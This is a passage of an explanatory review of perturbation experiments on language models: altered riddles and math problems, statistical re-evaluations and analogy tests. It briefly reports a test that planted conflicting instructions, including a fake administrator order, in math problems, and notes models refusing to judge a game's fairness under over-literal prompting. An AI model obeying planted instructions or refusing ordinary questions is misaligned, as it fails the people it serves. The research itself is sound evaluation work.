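In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024) measured the effect with problems in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which tempt people into quick wrong answers. In one original problem, a quantity doubles every day, so it reaches half its final size one day before the end. In the altered version, it grows by the same amount each day. Five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, averaged 86.8% on the originals of this type and 12.5% on the altered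 versions.

In another set of problems, workers make things together, so output depends on the number of workers. The altered problems have people walking together instead, so the number of people doesn't affect the distance. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 94.0% on the original problems to 33.3% on the altered ones. Across the five models, 52.8% of the errors on the altered problems came from carrying over the old method and including the number of people in the calculation.

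People found both of these altered sets easier than the originals. They did somewhat worse on a third set, which replaced adding two prices with adding two distances that share a stretch of road, but the models fell from 99.1% to 1.5%. The human comparison is limited because it used only five researchers from the same laboratory, who each did a fifth of the problems.

A model that gives the old answer might have treated the change as a typing mistake. Most people who ask about the surgeon mean the usual riddle, so silently correcting the question could be helpful. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, tested this explanation with 158 pairs of simple problems in Chinese. In one original, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other, and the question is when they will meet. In the altered version they drive away from each other, so they never meet. OpenAI's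 o1 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored 86% on the originals. On the altered problems, o1 scored 30% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 23%.

The researchers then told the models that the problems contained no mistakes and that they should follow the literal wording. On the altered problems, o1's score rose to 41% and R1's to 26%, so the typing-mistake explanation accounts for only a small part of the drop. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 82% to 44%. Models often became too strict about wording and, for example, refused to say whether a game was fair because nobody had defined fairness. As with the digits, making a system more responsive to changes that matter can also make it too sensitive to irrelevant details.

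Sometimes the right response to an altered problem is to refuse to calculate. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) tested five OpenAI models on 287 problems. In an old one that has misled many schoolchildren, a ship is carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and the pupil has to give the captain's age. o3, released in 2025, solved all 213 ordinary problems correctly every time. On the nonsensical problems, it calculated an answer without comment in 29% of cases, and in another 16% its response mentioned the oddity but still gave a calculated answer. GPT-5, released that August, did little better than o3 on a set of classic problems that require attention to the real world, giving acceptable answers 80.0% of the time, compared with 79.5% for o3.

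The review also cites a 2021 experiment in which researchers deleted the question from ordinary word problems. Models of the time still gave the expected answer to between 60% and 80% of the problems. Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that language models turn the text directly into a calculation without forming a picture of the situation. This explains the captain's age result, but it fits less well with their finding that o3 took the context into account 85% of the time on problems that can't be solved properly without real-world knowledge.

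The most recent evidence is from June 2026, when *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles and 30 near-copies with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because his horse is called Friday. In the near-copy he rides out on Monday, simply because Monday is three days after Friday. The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right and 50.7% of the near-copies. A hundred people showed the opposite pattern, getting 50.5% of the real riddles right and 80.5% of the near-copies.

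Memorization seems to be part of the reason. When the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word, some models reproduced many of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to answer the near-copy correctly. But the models gave trick answers to 82.7% of the real riddles and only 49.7% of the near-copies, so they often distinguished the two, and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually did.

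All nine models answered with their extended reasoning switched off, and it isn't clear how much switching it on would help. Yan and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models did no better than others on altered problems. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, from a newsletter by chorrocks, reports that in April 2026 DeepSeek R1 reasoned its way to the correct answer to a question about a car wash, then took the question for a riddle and abandoned that answer. In May it still took the question for a riddle but kept the correct answer. A single question can't show how common either outcome is.

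### Which changes belong in a test?

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deflating Deflationism* that arguments from brittleness assume a model with an ability should do well on any type of task for which that ability suffices. A change that lowers a model's score is therefore a fair test of an ability only if having that ability would be enough to cope with the change.

Some of the number changes that Ma and colleagues made are doubtful by this standard. In one original problem, the number of people infected by a virus doubles every day and the whole city is infected in 6 days, so half the city was infected after 5. In an altered version, the number triples daily and the question is when 1/27 of the city was infected. The principle is the same, but we have to go back three steps instead of one, because 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, so the answer is 3 days. In another version, the number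 triples every 3X days and the whole city is infected in 6Y days, so the answer is 6Y − 9X. The models averaged only 20.9% on problems like this, but someone could understand how infections multiply and still get them wrong because they are bad at algebra.

Other changes look harmless but alter the answer. In one classic problem from the word-problem review, Steve has four 2.5-metre planks and needs 1-metre planks. He can get eight, because the leftover half-metre pieces can't be joined into a plank. If he has four 2.5-litre containers of water instead, he can fill ten 1-litre bottles. A test-writer who treated this as a simple swap of objects, like ducks for hens, would expect the same number both times and mark a correct answer wrong.

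In all these experiments, people decide which changes matter. Tramèr and colleagues counted a digit as changed only if more than 70% of their human judges agreed on a new label. Yan and colleagues had moderators check every pair, and their instructions ruled out ambiguous changes. One example was moving a running race into space so that nobody can hear the starting gun, because a model might assume that the runners are inside a space station. Experts can reject many of the changes that test-writers make. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* describes an experiment that replaced the correct option in 100 medical questions with "None of the other answers". A clinical expert agreed that this was the only correct choice in just 68 of them.

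Fascendini and colleagues planned to accept only the intended answer to each item. While marking, they noticed that some real riddles also had a sensible literal answer and that some near-copies could be explained by a trick. They accept these alternatives in their main results, and the models do worse on the near-copies under either marking scheme. These cases still show that a(x) is sometimes a set of acceptable answers. The surgeon in the original riddle could be the boy's mother or a second father, and a model that switches between these answers after a paraphrase has made no mistake, even though m(t(x)) ≠ m(x).

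Experts can also reject answers that a benchmark counts as correct. Strohmaier and colleagues examined 100 problems from SVAMP, a popular benchmark, and judged nine of them nonsensical. The answer key gives a number for these problems, but the reviewers wanted the model to decline or to repair the problem.

Even when everyone agrees on the right answers, which group scores higher can depend on the proportion of real riddles to near-copies in the test. With equal numbers of each, the nine models averaged about 68% and the hundred people about 66%. If p is the share of real riddles, the separate scores for the two kinds of item give overall scores of 50.7 + 34.2p per cent for the models and 80.5 − 30.0p per cent for the people. The models score higher than the people only if p is above roughly 0.46. A tester could therefore make either group look like the better reasoners by including more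 of one kind of item, without rewriting any of them.

Ma and colleagues separately tested o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024. New numbers barely affected its accuracy, but it averaged only 10.0% when the wording stayed similar and the mathematical principle changed. The model would therefore seem to understand these problems or not depending on which change a test used. Both results fit the more precise claim that the model could carry out a method on new numbers but was bad at telling when the method applied.

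A paired score protects against some of this, because extra paraphrases can't raise it, but someone still has to choose the answer-changing member of each pair. That choice depends on what the tester wants to know, as do the weights that decide whether an apprentice mechanic has an ability. A test of whether a model understands exponential growth should include cases where growth is linear, since part of understanding the idea is knowing where it doesn't apply. Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who create a dataset write the edits themselves, without watching how a model responds, and publish them with the original questions. Doing so requires them to say in advance what would satisfy them, as Pfungst did with Hans, and prevents them from picking changes to suit a verdict they have already reached.

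## What have perturbation experiments on language models found?

Researchers have perturbed many kinds of tasks, from letter-string analogies to stories about false beliefs. The clearest evidence on how well these findings hold up comes from grade-school math word problems, because several teams have studied the same 100 problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose these from GSM8K in 2024 as the basis for their templates.

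In one of the original problems, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. A tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys, so there are 14 balls in the tube. In the template, the numbers can change as long as they still add up. The researchers generated 50 variants from each of 100 templates, which gave them 5,000 questions, or 50 complete tests with one variant of every problem. They tested 25 models, from small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. The prompts included eight solved examples with step-by-step working.

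Most models did worse on the variants. Gemma2-9b-it, a small model from Google, got 87.0% of the originals right and averaged 79.1% on the variants. Its best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, although all 50 tests contained the same problems with different details. Changing only the names did not lower its score (88.6%), but changing only the numbers lowered it to 83.1%. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, from 95.0% on the originals to 94.9% on the variants.

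The researchers also varied the length of the problems. In one problem, a phone call costs 60 cents a minute for the first 10 minutes and 50 cents a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs 31 dollars. A harder version adds a second price cut after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over 10 dollars, so the same call costs 18 dollars. Gemma2-9b-it scored 84.4% with one clause removed, 79.1% on the normal variants, 68.1% with one clause added and 41.8% with two added.

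Mirzadeh and colleagues took this accelerating fall as support for their hypothesis that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and do not reason logically. If every clause added one step with the same risk of error, each clause would multiply the score by the same factor. The actual factors are 0.94, 0.86 and 0.61. But a conditional discount is harder to handle than another price, and the researchers note that a clause doesn't always add exactly one step. GPT-4o still scored 88.0% with two extra clauses.

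### Testing 20 of the models again

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked whether the drops on the ordinary variants were large enough to rule out chance. The 5,000 answers are not independent, because a model that can't handle a price that changes partway through a phone call will fail most of the 50 variants of that problem for the same reason. If a model always got either all or none of a problem's variants right, 5,000 answers would provide no more evidence than 100. A calculation that treats the answers as independent makes small drops look much more certain than they are.

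The researchers therefore used a mixed model, a statistical model that gives every problem its own level of difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁V + u_q

Here p is the probability of a right answer, and V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. The random effect u_q is an adjustment for problem q that applies equally to the original and its 50 variants, so β₁ measures the effect of being a variant. If β₁ is about −0.7, the odds of a right answer on a variant are half the odds on the original. To see how much β₁ might vary by chance, the researchers resampled the 100 problems 2,000 times, keeping each problem together with its variants, and refitted the model each time.

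Of the 20 open-weight models tested, which had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, 19 scored lower on the variants. Only eight of the drops were statistically significant, meaning that a result that extreme would have less than a 5% chance of arising if the variants were no harder. Testing 20 models gives 20 chances of a false alarm. After a correction for this, only the drop for Microsoft's phi-2, from 60.0% to 39.7%, was still significant.

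A drop that isn't statistically significant can still be real, because with only 100 problems the method can detect only fairly large effects in a single model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell by 7.1 points, and the data are compatible with anything from a severe drop to a very slight improvement. The general tendency is probably real, since it would be odd for 19 models out of 20 to get worse if variants made no difference. However, the 20 models don't count as 20 independent results, because they all answered the same questions and many are closely related. After the re-evaluation, we can no longer be confident that any particular model does worse on variants, and there is less reason to blame the general tendency on poor reasoning.

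The numbers in the variants are larger. In Sophie's problem the original answer is 14, but the template draws answers from between 85 and 200. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers didn't increase significantly overall. Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers in the two sets of questions and found a clear shift upwards. At the point where the sets differ most, the share of numbers below that point differs by 12 percentage points. They then gave each question a score for its load of digits:

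γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

γ is a sum over the whole numbers written in digits in the question. A question containing 44 and 58 has a γ of about 3.4, and adding a digit to each number would raise it to about 5.4. When the researchers added γ to the mixed model, the effect of being a variant was no longer significant for four of the eight language models.

Długosz and colleagues also asked these eight models to write a short program for each problem, and had a computer run it. Phi-2 lost 17.0 points on the variants when the prompt laid out the problem in ordinary language, but 2.2 points, which is within the range of chance, when a similarly structured prompt asked for a program. Phi-2 seems to have often set up the new problems correctly and then got the arithmetic wrong. They don't count this as a failure of reasoning, though it would matter to anyone testing arithmetic. For two other models, Mathstral-7B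 and the base version of Gemma-2-9b, they found no explanation for the losses except patterns learned in training.

The re-evaluation isn't exactly comparable with the 2024 results. Some scores differ by more than 20 points, probably because the downloadable models have changed and the original paper didn't record the versions. The re-evaluation also leaves out the four OpenAI models, for practical and economic reasons. It doesn't cover the harder versions or the test with irrelevant clauses, so it doesn't test the most widely quoted result of the 2024 study.

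### Clauses that should make no difference

That result comes from problems like the one about Oliver's kiwis, to which Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. Accuracy fell by 65.7 percentage points for Phi-3-mini, 32.0 for GPT-4o and 17.5 for o1-preview. Most of these drops are too large to be explained by which 100 problems happened to be chosen.

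To help the models, the researchers then showed them eight solved variants of the same problem, each without the extra clause. Phi-3-medium barely improved, from 29.4% to 30.2%. Mistral-7B, a weaker model, rose from 16.2% to 62.5%. It had scored only 44.5% on the original GSM8K questions, so it may have ignored the clause by copying the method in the solved examples, without judging the clause irrelevant.

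Apple, where most of the researchers worked, didn't release these questions. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to recreate them. Claude Opus 4.6 added a distracting clause to each of 1,000 variants, of which 945 were usable. On these, the version of GPT-4o available in 2024 showed almost the same drop as in the original paper. But many of the clauses might reasonably have affected the answer, so GPT-5.5 kept only the 117 it classified as irrelevant. On those 117, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the losses was distinguishable from zero.

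According to the post, the models were making a sensible inference, since someone who mentions that some of the fruit is small perhaps wants it left out. This probably explains part of the 2024 result, because the same GPT-4o did well once the doubtful clauses were gone. But the filter discarded seven out of eight clauses, and the clauses that lead a model into mistakes are also likely to be the ones a model labels ambiguous. Some of the filter's decisions are hard to defend. It rejected a clause about an item's price last month but kept one about days a worker had taken off in an earlier month. When Claude Opus 4.6 sorted the clauses instead, it kept 36% of them, and the two models' labels agreed only modestly, although the drops were still indistinguishable from zero.

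So Claude Opus 4.6 can ignore clauses that are plainly irrelevant. The original questions would be needed to tell how much of the 65-point drop came from ambiguity. The kiwi problem, at least, isn't very ambiguous, because a small kiwi is still a kiwi. Scores also can't show whether a model misread the clause or took it as a hint, so answering that requires research on what happens inside models.

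### Alice's brother

The Alice in Wonderland problem has no large numbers or distracting clauses. In one version, Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. If Alice has M sisters, the answer is M + 1, however many brothers she has.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, put four pairs of numbers, none above seven, into this template. They ran each version of the problem at least 30 times per model and prompt. The June 2023 release of GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair and almost never with another, in 60 runs of each. The same thing happened with prompts that encouraged careful thinking and with prompts that allowed only a number as the answer.

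The researchers used control questions to find out which step was going wrong. They kept the opening sentence about Alice's family and changed only the question.

| Question | Answer | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | Seeing that sisters share brothers |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | Choosing and doing an addition |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | Counting Alice as a girl |
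| How many sisters does Alice's brother have? | M + 1 | Counting Alice among her brother's sisters |

Models reliably solved the three control questions with every pair of numbers. The control question about girls needs the same sum as the main question and has the same answer, so bad arithmetic and trouble reading the numbers can't explain the failures on the main question. A drop in the score alone would not rule out these explanations. The remaining difficulty is working out the family from the brother's point of view.

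Sixty runs establish that GPT-4 treated those versions differently. They can't show how it handles family relations in general, just as 50 variants of one word problem can't stand in for 50 problems. Nezhurina and colleagues therefore wrote more problems with the same structure, including one about male and female friends, and found similar swings. The reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, released in 2024 and 2025, did much better on average, but their performance still fluctuated when only the numbers changed.

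The original Alice problem has become less useful as a test since the researchers published it. When they compared old and new versions, they found signs that the problem had leaked into the training data of later models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on Alice problems, and it went from failing all the variations to doing well on them. A high score on Alice problems is now weak evidence of how a model would do on similar problems about other families.

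### How much depends on the wording?

A model can also go wrong on some wordings of a question and not on others, even when the numbers and names stay as they were. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured how much this contributes to the ups and downs in a model's results. They took eight popular benchmarks and made changes that preserve the answer, such as typos, extra spaces, quotation marks around the prompt and paraphrases. Let Y be 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't. The variance of Y then splits into two parts:

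Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | question]) + E[Var(Y | question)]

The first term is the variance between questions, which is large if the model always gets some questions right and others wrong. The second is the variance within questions, which is large if the model gets the same question right in one wording and wrong in another. Suppose a model answers two questions in four wordings each, and gets one right every time and the other right twice. The total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 is between questions and 0.125 is within them, so wording accounts for two-thirds of the total.

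In most of the open-weight models, wording accounted for about half of the variance. In the two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, it accounted for more than a quarter. A model can make few errors even when wording accounts for much of its variance. If a model got 99 questions right in every wording and the hundredth right in half of them, about half of its variance would come from wording, although it would be right 99.5% of the time. The researchers also ran each wording only once, so some of the variance they attribute to wording may be random variation between runs.

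The drops in accuracy are easier to interpret. For each type of change, Romanou and colleagues took the most harmful example and averaged the loss over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Typos and other damage to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by up to 6.5 points and GPT-5's by up to 9.3. Paraphrases lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by only 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more. In a separate test with three kinds of damage to words, letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step raised its accuracy but reduced the loss only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

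Losses of a few points matter most when people compare models. A single type of change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. A leaderboard that uses only one wording may therefore put the wrong model first, even if every model would answer most questions correctly in any wording.

Averages over randomly chosen changes can also make a model look more robust than it is. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) searched for the variants of a template that a model finds hardest. They altered the names and numbers one at a time, keeping the changes that moved the model's internal activity further from its activity during correct solutions to the same template. The resulting drops in performance were up to five times larger than with random variants. All seven models were older open-weight ones, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, so the figure may not apply to newer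 models, but the distinction between typical and worst cases will. Random sampling is suitable for testing whether a model usually copes, but a test of whether it can be made to fail should use a search.

### What do newer models still get wrong?

Golsefid's *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (August 2026) returned to the original 100 problems with a much wider set of changes. A language model wrote 5,673 altered problems, of which 4,473 passed automatic checks. Six of the seven types of change preserve the answer. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the correct response is to point this out rather than give a number.

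Golsefid summarizes the results with a measure called stability:

S = Σ cᵢdᵢ / Σ dᵢ

Here cᵢ is the mark for answer i, usually 1 or 0, and dᵢ is the share of the text that the edit changed. This is the same weighted proportion that philosophers use for abilities, with heavier weights for bigger edits. Edit size is a crude measure of difficulty, because swapping one word in the surgeon riddle would get almost no weight while a paragraph of harmless padding would get a lot. The table gives stability as a percentage, with ordinary accuracy in the first row.

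| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Typos and noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Formatting | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Extra background | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |
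| Unanswerable | 69.5 | 66.2 | 70.9 | 76.8 |

The two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were almost unaffected by the first five types of change. Of the four models, only GPT-4o mini did noticeably worse when irrelevant sentences were added, although such sentences had greatly lowered models' accuracy in 2024. This agrees with the filtered results in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*. Both results have the same limitation, because the tests included only sentences that a language model had judged irrelevant.

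All four models did worse when the problem came with conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild suggestion to use the wrong operation to a line written to look like an order from an administrator. Answers were scored on the assumption that the model should ignore these instructions and solve the original problem. A model that follows them has followed the wrong instructions, but that does not necessarily mean it misunderstood the arithmetic.

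The unanswerable problems are more revealing because the results depended heavily on why a problem had no answer. When essential information was missing, the models noticed 92% to 95% of the time. When the problem rested on an impossible premise, the three larger models noticed only 7% or 8% of the time and otherwise usually calculated a number. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at ordinary problems, noticed 47% of the time. The prompt asked for a numerical answer in a fixed format, which might have discouraged objections, but the models still objected to missing information under the same prompt. A weakness of the study is that GPT-4o mini marked all these responses, including its own. Still, the results fit Strohmaier and colleagues' finding that o3 often calculated answers to nonsensical problems.

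Longer chains of inference also remain difficult, at least for open-weight reasoning models. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of rules such as "either Ann is on the Blue team or Bob is on the Red team" and asked whether all the rules could be true together. In one set of lists, the rules formed a loop of contradictions, so they couldn't all be true. Qwen3-Next recognized this every time with 5 rules and 76.7% of the time with 100. A reasoning model from Microsoft's Phi family fell from 83.3% to zero. Longer lists involve the same principle but require keeping track of more, so failing on them is weaker evidence of misunderstanding than failing with 5 rules would be.

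In the same experiment, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered "yes" for almost every list of 10 rules, so it got all the consistent lists right but only 1.7% of the contradictory ones. When it had to support a "yes" by naming an arrangement that satisfied the rules, it succeeded 1.7% of the time.

On grade-school problems, the failures that made these tests famous have mostly disappeared in the stronger models. By 2024, changing names and numbers had little effect on GPT-4o's performance, and by 2026 the better models could also ignore a plainly irrelevant sentence. Damaged text still lowers even Claude Opus 4.5's scores by several points on harder benchmarks. The larger failures that persist tend to involve problems that look as if they should be solved in the usual way but shouldn't be. Examples include problems with impossible premises and the near-copies of riddles that Fascendini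 and colleagues tried on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

It is uncertain how far this holds for the best models of late 2026. Newer models have since replaced all those tested, and some of the most recent tests, including those with reworded questions and near-copies of riddles, restricted the models' reasoning. The failures on impossible premises are harder to attribute to restricted reasoning, because the reasoning model o4-mini did no better on them than GPT-4o mini.

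## Does failing a perturbation test show a lack of understanding?

A student gets high marks on every arithmetic test her tutor sets, so the tutor concludes that she has learned arithmetic. Then she takes tests by other teachers and does no better than guessing. Now the tutor suspects that she cheated, or that he reused old questions and she had memorized the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues use this example to introduce the "robustness strategy", their name for an argument that critics of language models base on brittleness:

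1. If a model has an ability, it should succeed robustly on every type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails at a task of this type.
3. So we should be less confident that the model has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of the model's successes.

The conclusion is only that we should be less confident, and how much less depends on the competing explanations. In the student's case, memorization explains both the high marks and the later guessing, while knowing arithmetic explains only the high marks. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the argument can work, but they object mainly that a failure often has an equally good explanation in which the model does have the ability.

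### Competence, performance and the letters in "strawberry"

The mechanic with a fever performed badly although she was still competent. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced this distinction between competence and performance, and Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf applied it to language models in 2024. According to Grzankowski and colleagues, Millière and Rathkopf give three reasons why a model might perform below its competence: limits on computation, interference between mechanisms inside the model, and auxiliary demands. An auxiliary demand is something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. The bigger numbers in the GSM8K variants were an auxiliary demand if the test was meant to measure reasoning, but not if it was meant to measure arithmetic.

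A simple case is counting the r's in "strawberry", which language models were notorious for getting wrong. A model receives the word as tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as ten letters, so the question is a little like asking someone to count the letters in a word they have only heard. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore compare the failure to a problem with perception rather than with thought.

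Someone who has only heard a word can still count its letters by spelling it out. A model can do the same if it has room to work, so we can test whether its miscounts show a lack of understanding by giving it that room. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes an experiment in which six models repeatedly answered five letter-counting questions, 3,000 times in total with reasoning switched off and 3,000 times with it set to high. They were right 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% of the time with it. The two Claude models made no mistakes in either setting. Since the same models could nearly always count the letters when they reasoned, their mistakes without reasoning were failures of performance.

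Millière and Rathkopf think people judge models with an anthropocentric bias, which has two forms. One is to overlook auxiliary demands and treat every failure as a lack of competence. The other is to assume that a model's solution isn't general just because it differs from a person's, even when it works as well. The opposite mistake is to blame an auxiliary demand without checking whether the model succeeds without it.

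### How much should one failure count?

Bayes' rule shows what is at stake in these excuses. Let U be the claim that a model understands something and F the event that it fails a test of it. Then

P(U | F) = P(F | U)P(U) / [P(F | U)P(U) + P(F | not U)P(not U)]

P(U) is our confidence in U before the test, and P(U | F) is what it should be after a failure. Suppose we start undecided, at 0.5. A model that understands would fail this test with probability 0.3, and one that doesn't would fail with probability 0.9. The probability of understanding falls to

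0.15 / (0.15 + 0.45) = 0.25

Now suppose the test also involves precise counting, which trips up even models that understand, so that P(F | U) is 0.8. The probability then falls only to

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.45) ≈ 0.47

The failure tells us very little in the second case, because we would have expected it either way.

More failures don't necessarily provide much more evidence against understanding. Each failure multiplies the odds of understanding by P(F | U) / P(F | not U), which is 1/3 in the first case and 8/9 in the second. It would take more than nine failures of the second kind to lower the odds as much as one of the first. This calculation also assumes that the failures are independent. If the same trouble with counting causes all of them, the tenth adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

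People can also disagree about whether the auxiliary demand matters. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that it does should use 0.55 for P(F | U), which puts P(U | F) at about 0.38. All these figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any test, but they show what kind of evidence would help. If a tester can show that the model counts well enough, P(F | U) falls back towards 0.3, and the failure becomes much stronger evidence against understanding.

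### Letter strings in strange alphabets

If abcd changes to abce, what does ijkl change to? Most people say ijkm. Douglas Hofstadter invented puzzles like this in the 1980s to study analogy, because they require almost no knowledge beyond the alphabet. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave a set of them to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 did better overall, and it tended to do worse on the problems the students found harder. It also beat 40 students at a new task called Digit Matrices, in which the solver uses the pattern in a three-by-three grid of numbers to fill in the missing entry. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve analogy problems without training on them.

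Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, objected that letter-string puzzles are on the web and might have been in GPT-3's training data. They changed the puzzles by shuffling the alphabet, so that it began x y l k w b f z t n j r q a, and by having letters move two places instead of one. In this alphabet, if xylk changes to xylb, then tnjr should change to tnja. GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10% on four of the six types of puzzle, while 121 students still did well on all six.

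GPT-3 still did about as well as before on the other two types, removing a repeated letter and sorting letters into order. Hodel and West point out that these can be solved by deleting or rearranging letters already in the string, without finding a new one in the alphabet. They conclude that GPT-3's earlier success came from its training data. But the results could equally well mean that GPT-3 saw the analogy and had trouble locating letters in an unfamiliar list. Their check that GPT-3 could handle the new alphabet was also weak. It required GPT-3 to keep only 30% of its original accuracy on easier versions, and on one type of problem GPT-3 fell below that threshold.

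The dispute also illustrates another of Grzankowski and colleagues' objections, that nobody has said how new a question must be to rule out memorization. Changing the names in a false-belief story hardly makes it new, but changing the events and beliefs might. Without a standard set in advance, critics can dismiss any variant a model passes as too familiar, and defenders can dismiss any variant it fails as too strange. People also depend on familiar material, so the standard can't require an ability to work equally well on everything.

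Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied how unfamiliar the alphabet was by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 of its letters, or by replacing the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right and GPT-4 got 45%. People's accuracy stayed fairly steady as the alphabets became less familiar, but the models' accuracy dropped. On harder problems, such as applying a change to a string in reverse order, people did badly too. With three such complications, people got 26% right and GPT-4 got 20%, so failing these problems is weak evidence about whether a solver can reason by analogy.

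Lewis and Mitchell also asked the models for the next or previous letter in each new alphabet, and the models usually answered correctly. Since the simplest problems involve moving only one place, it is harder to attribute the models' errors to trouble with the alphabet. It is even harder to find such an explanation for their result on Digit Matrices. Lewis and Mitchell moved the missing entry from its usual place in the bottom right corner to random positions. GPT-4's accuracy dropped from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. This version has no unfamiliar alphabet, and GPT-4 correctly located the gap in all nine positions when asked about a simple grid.

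Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabets test counting as well as analogy. To apply a rule like "two places further on", a solver must convert letters into positions, and language models are bad at counting items in a list. They let GPT-4 write and run short programs. Without being told to, it used these to look up the positions of letters, and then worked out the rule and applied it. It then did about as well as people, though it still got 50 of 120 problems wrong. In 23 of those 50, it had followed a different rule that also fitted the example. It did just as well with a newly shuffled alphabet, which makes memorization unlikely.

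In this comparison, GPT-4 could reason step by step when it had code but had to give only the answer when it didn't, so some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning. Better evidence about counting comes from a small set of ten problems that asked GPT-4 to extend a sequence with the letter two places after the last. It solved the one problem where it used code to measure the gap in the example, and got the other nine wrong when it didn't measure the gap that way.

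Dismissing the result because people don't solve these puzzles by writing programs would be the second form of anthropocentric bias. It matters more which system the claim is about. In Chen and colleagues' terms, GPT-4 with a code tool is an embedded system, and its success shows that the model can find the rule when the tool keeps track of positions. On its own, the model couldn't solve many of the problems, at least when it had to answer immediately.

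In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) then gave easy letter-string problems to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models. All three groups attempted five problems in the Latin alphabet, then the same five in the Greek alphabet and in an ordered list of keyboard symbols. The journal version, which Mitchell co-wrote, appeared in 2026.

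| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o easily beat the children on puzzles in the Latin alphabet but lost to them on puzzles with symbols. If we looked only at the Latin-alphabet results, we would rank it above the children, but the children seem to have grasped something about these puzzles that doesn't depend on the alphabet.

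Stevenson and colleagues then checked whether the models could find the letters one or two places before or after a given one. Llama did badly at this with symbols, so its low score on the symbol analogies may be due to trouble counting along the list. Claude 3.5 did well at it in all three alphabets, yet its score on the analogies still fell from 68% to 46%. Trouble with counting may therefore explain Llama's scores, but it doesn't explain Claude 3.5's very well, although both models have the same pattern of scores in the table.

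The study doesn't answer Webb and colleagues' reply, because it limited the models to ten tokens per answer, too few to write out positions or a program. The results are good evidence that those models, unlike children, couldn't transfer the puzzle to a new alphabet when answering immediately. They are weak evidence about what the same models could do with time to work, and even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, since all four tested models date from 2024.

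### What does Anna think is in the container?
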